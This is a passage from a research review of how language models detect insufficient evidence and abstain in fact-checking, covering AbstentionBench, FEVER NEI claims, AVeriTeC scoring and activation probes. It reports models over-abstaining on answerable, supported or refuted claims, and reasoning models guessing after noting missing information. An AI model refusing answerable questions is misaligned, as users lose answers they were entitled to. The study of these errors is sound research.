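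Training four models with this reward raised the share of correct abstentions by 0.175 on average, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 0.03, and shortened the reasoning by 44%. A plain reward for correct answers and correct abstentions also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 0.02. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving credit for abstaining at all, and the extra term mainly saves computation. Because the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, the experiment doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of missing information, such as a passage that lacks a bridge fact.

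### Models with real passages

AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model detects that a question is incomplete, whereas a system that retrieves documents has to detect that a relevant document is incomplete. According to the summary in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, large models in Joren and colleagues' sufficient-context tests tended to answer when the context was insufficient, while small ones also abstained or made mistakes when it was sufficient. Those tests, too, used the leading models of 2024, but the newer models in *Load-Bearing Context* also tended to answer when necessary information was missing.

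*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports results for Qwen 3.5 9B, a 2026 model, on 65 NEI claims from FEVER. In the small stores of annotated passages, 39 of the claims had no passage on their subject, and the model got 38 of them right. The other 26 had passages that annotators had selected for a closely related claim, and the model got only 11 of those right. With all of Wikipedia to search, it got 14 of the 65 right, and 48 of its 51 errors were support or refute verdicts. The experiment involved no training on random passages, yet the model showed the same split between unrelated and related text.

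Abstaining too often is also common. Ten open models read the same evidence for 215 claims labeled as supported or refuted. After a program checked the models' verdicts, the final verdict was NEI for 17 to 82 of these claims, depending on the model. Among the Qwen models, the one with 9 billion parameters had 17 NEI verdicts, the one with 27 billion had 37, and the one with 122 billion had 28. Some of these verdicts may be right, because in this part of the study the researchers didn't check whether the evidence was sufficient.

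### AVeriTeC's "not enough evidence" class

AVeriTeC's claims come from real fact-checks, so its "not enough evidence" label is a more natural test. The winner of the first competition scored 63%, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). The winner of the second scored 33.17%, according to Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the second competition used newer claims and allowed only open models on a single graphics card, with about a minute per claim. Its scoring also replaced word matching with a language model that checks whether a system found the facts in the annotators' evidence.

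Neither winning score is a good measure of abstention. In the 2025 test set, only 4.2% of the 1,000 claims are labeled "not enough evidence" and 1.7% are labeled as having conflicting evidence. A system that never used either label could still get 94.1% of the verdicts right. A correct verdict earns credit only if the system's evidence covers enough of the annotators' evidence. A system that searches, finds nothing useful and rightly answers "not enough evidence" may therefore get no credit.

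The figure below 0.1 for both classes, which *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* attributes to the second competition, needs the same context. If it refers to F1, always answering "not enough evidence" would score

2 × 0.042 / (1 + 0.042) = 0.08.

The class has only 42 claims, so an F1 below 0.1 means that the systems did little or no better than this constant answer. But a few correct verdicts would change the score noticeably, and the headline results can't confirm it because these claims barely affect them.

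Giving a model good evidence raises the score, but not enough to make the label reliable. With the annotators' questions and answers, the Qwen system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* returned NEI for 30 of 100 claims. These included six of the seven claims that annotators had labelled "not enough evidence", and 19 refuted claims. Recall was therefore 0.86, precision 0.20 and F1 0.32. The model itself chose only 12 of the 30 verdicts. Rules in the surrounding program imposed the other 18, for example when the model cited no passage that supported its verdict. Some of the refuted claims came from satirical websites, and the model did not treat a claim's origin as proof that the event hadn't happened. As with the bacon case, part of the disagreement is about how much a reader may infer.

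### What a probe can show

A model may detect that evidence is insufficient and answer anyway. The reasoning models did this visibly when they noted missing information and then guessed. To find cases that don't show in the output, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. Luo and colleagues, for example, used a fixed direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations as a probe, and it carried over to new datasets much better than fine-tuning did.

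That result is encouraging, but a probe can rely on artifacts as easily as a verifier can. If the insufficient-evidence examples used to train it contain random passages, the probe may detect a change of topic, which any capable model represents. High accuracy on new datasets helps rule this out only if their unanswerable questions don't share the same cue. The best check is to fit the probe on one construction family and test it on the others, as Qiu and colleagues did with verifiers. Probes also need examples from the middle rows of the table on knowledge and context. Otherwise, a direction that seems to encode missing evidence may instead encode how unfamiliar the question is.

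A probe that passes these tests shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test use directly by strengthening or weakening the direction inside the model and checking whether the model starts to decline questions with insufficient contexts while still answering the rest.

Probes could also help explain why Qwen lost nearly all its ability to recognize hard cases after fine-tuning on placeholders. The model may no longer represent the gap in the evidence, or it may still represent the gap but no longer act on it. Fitting a probe before that training and applying it afterwards, on the human-checked SciFact cases, could help distinguish these explanations.
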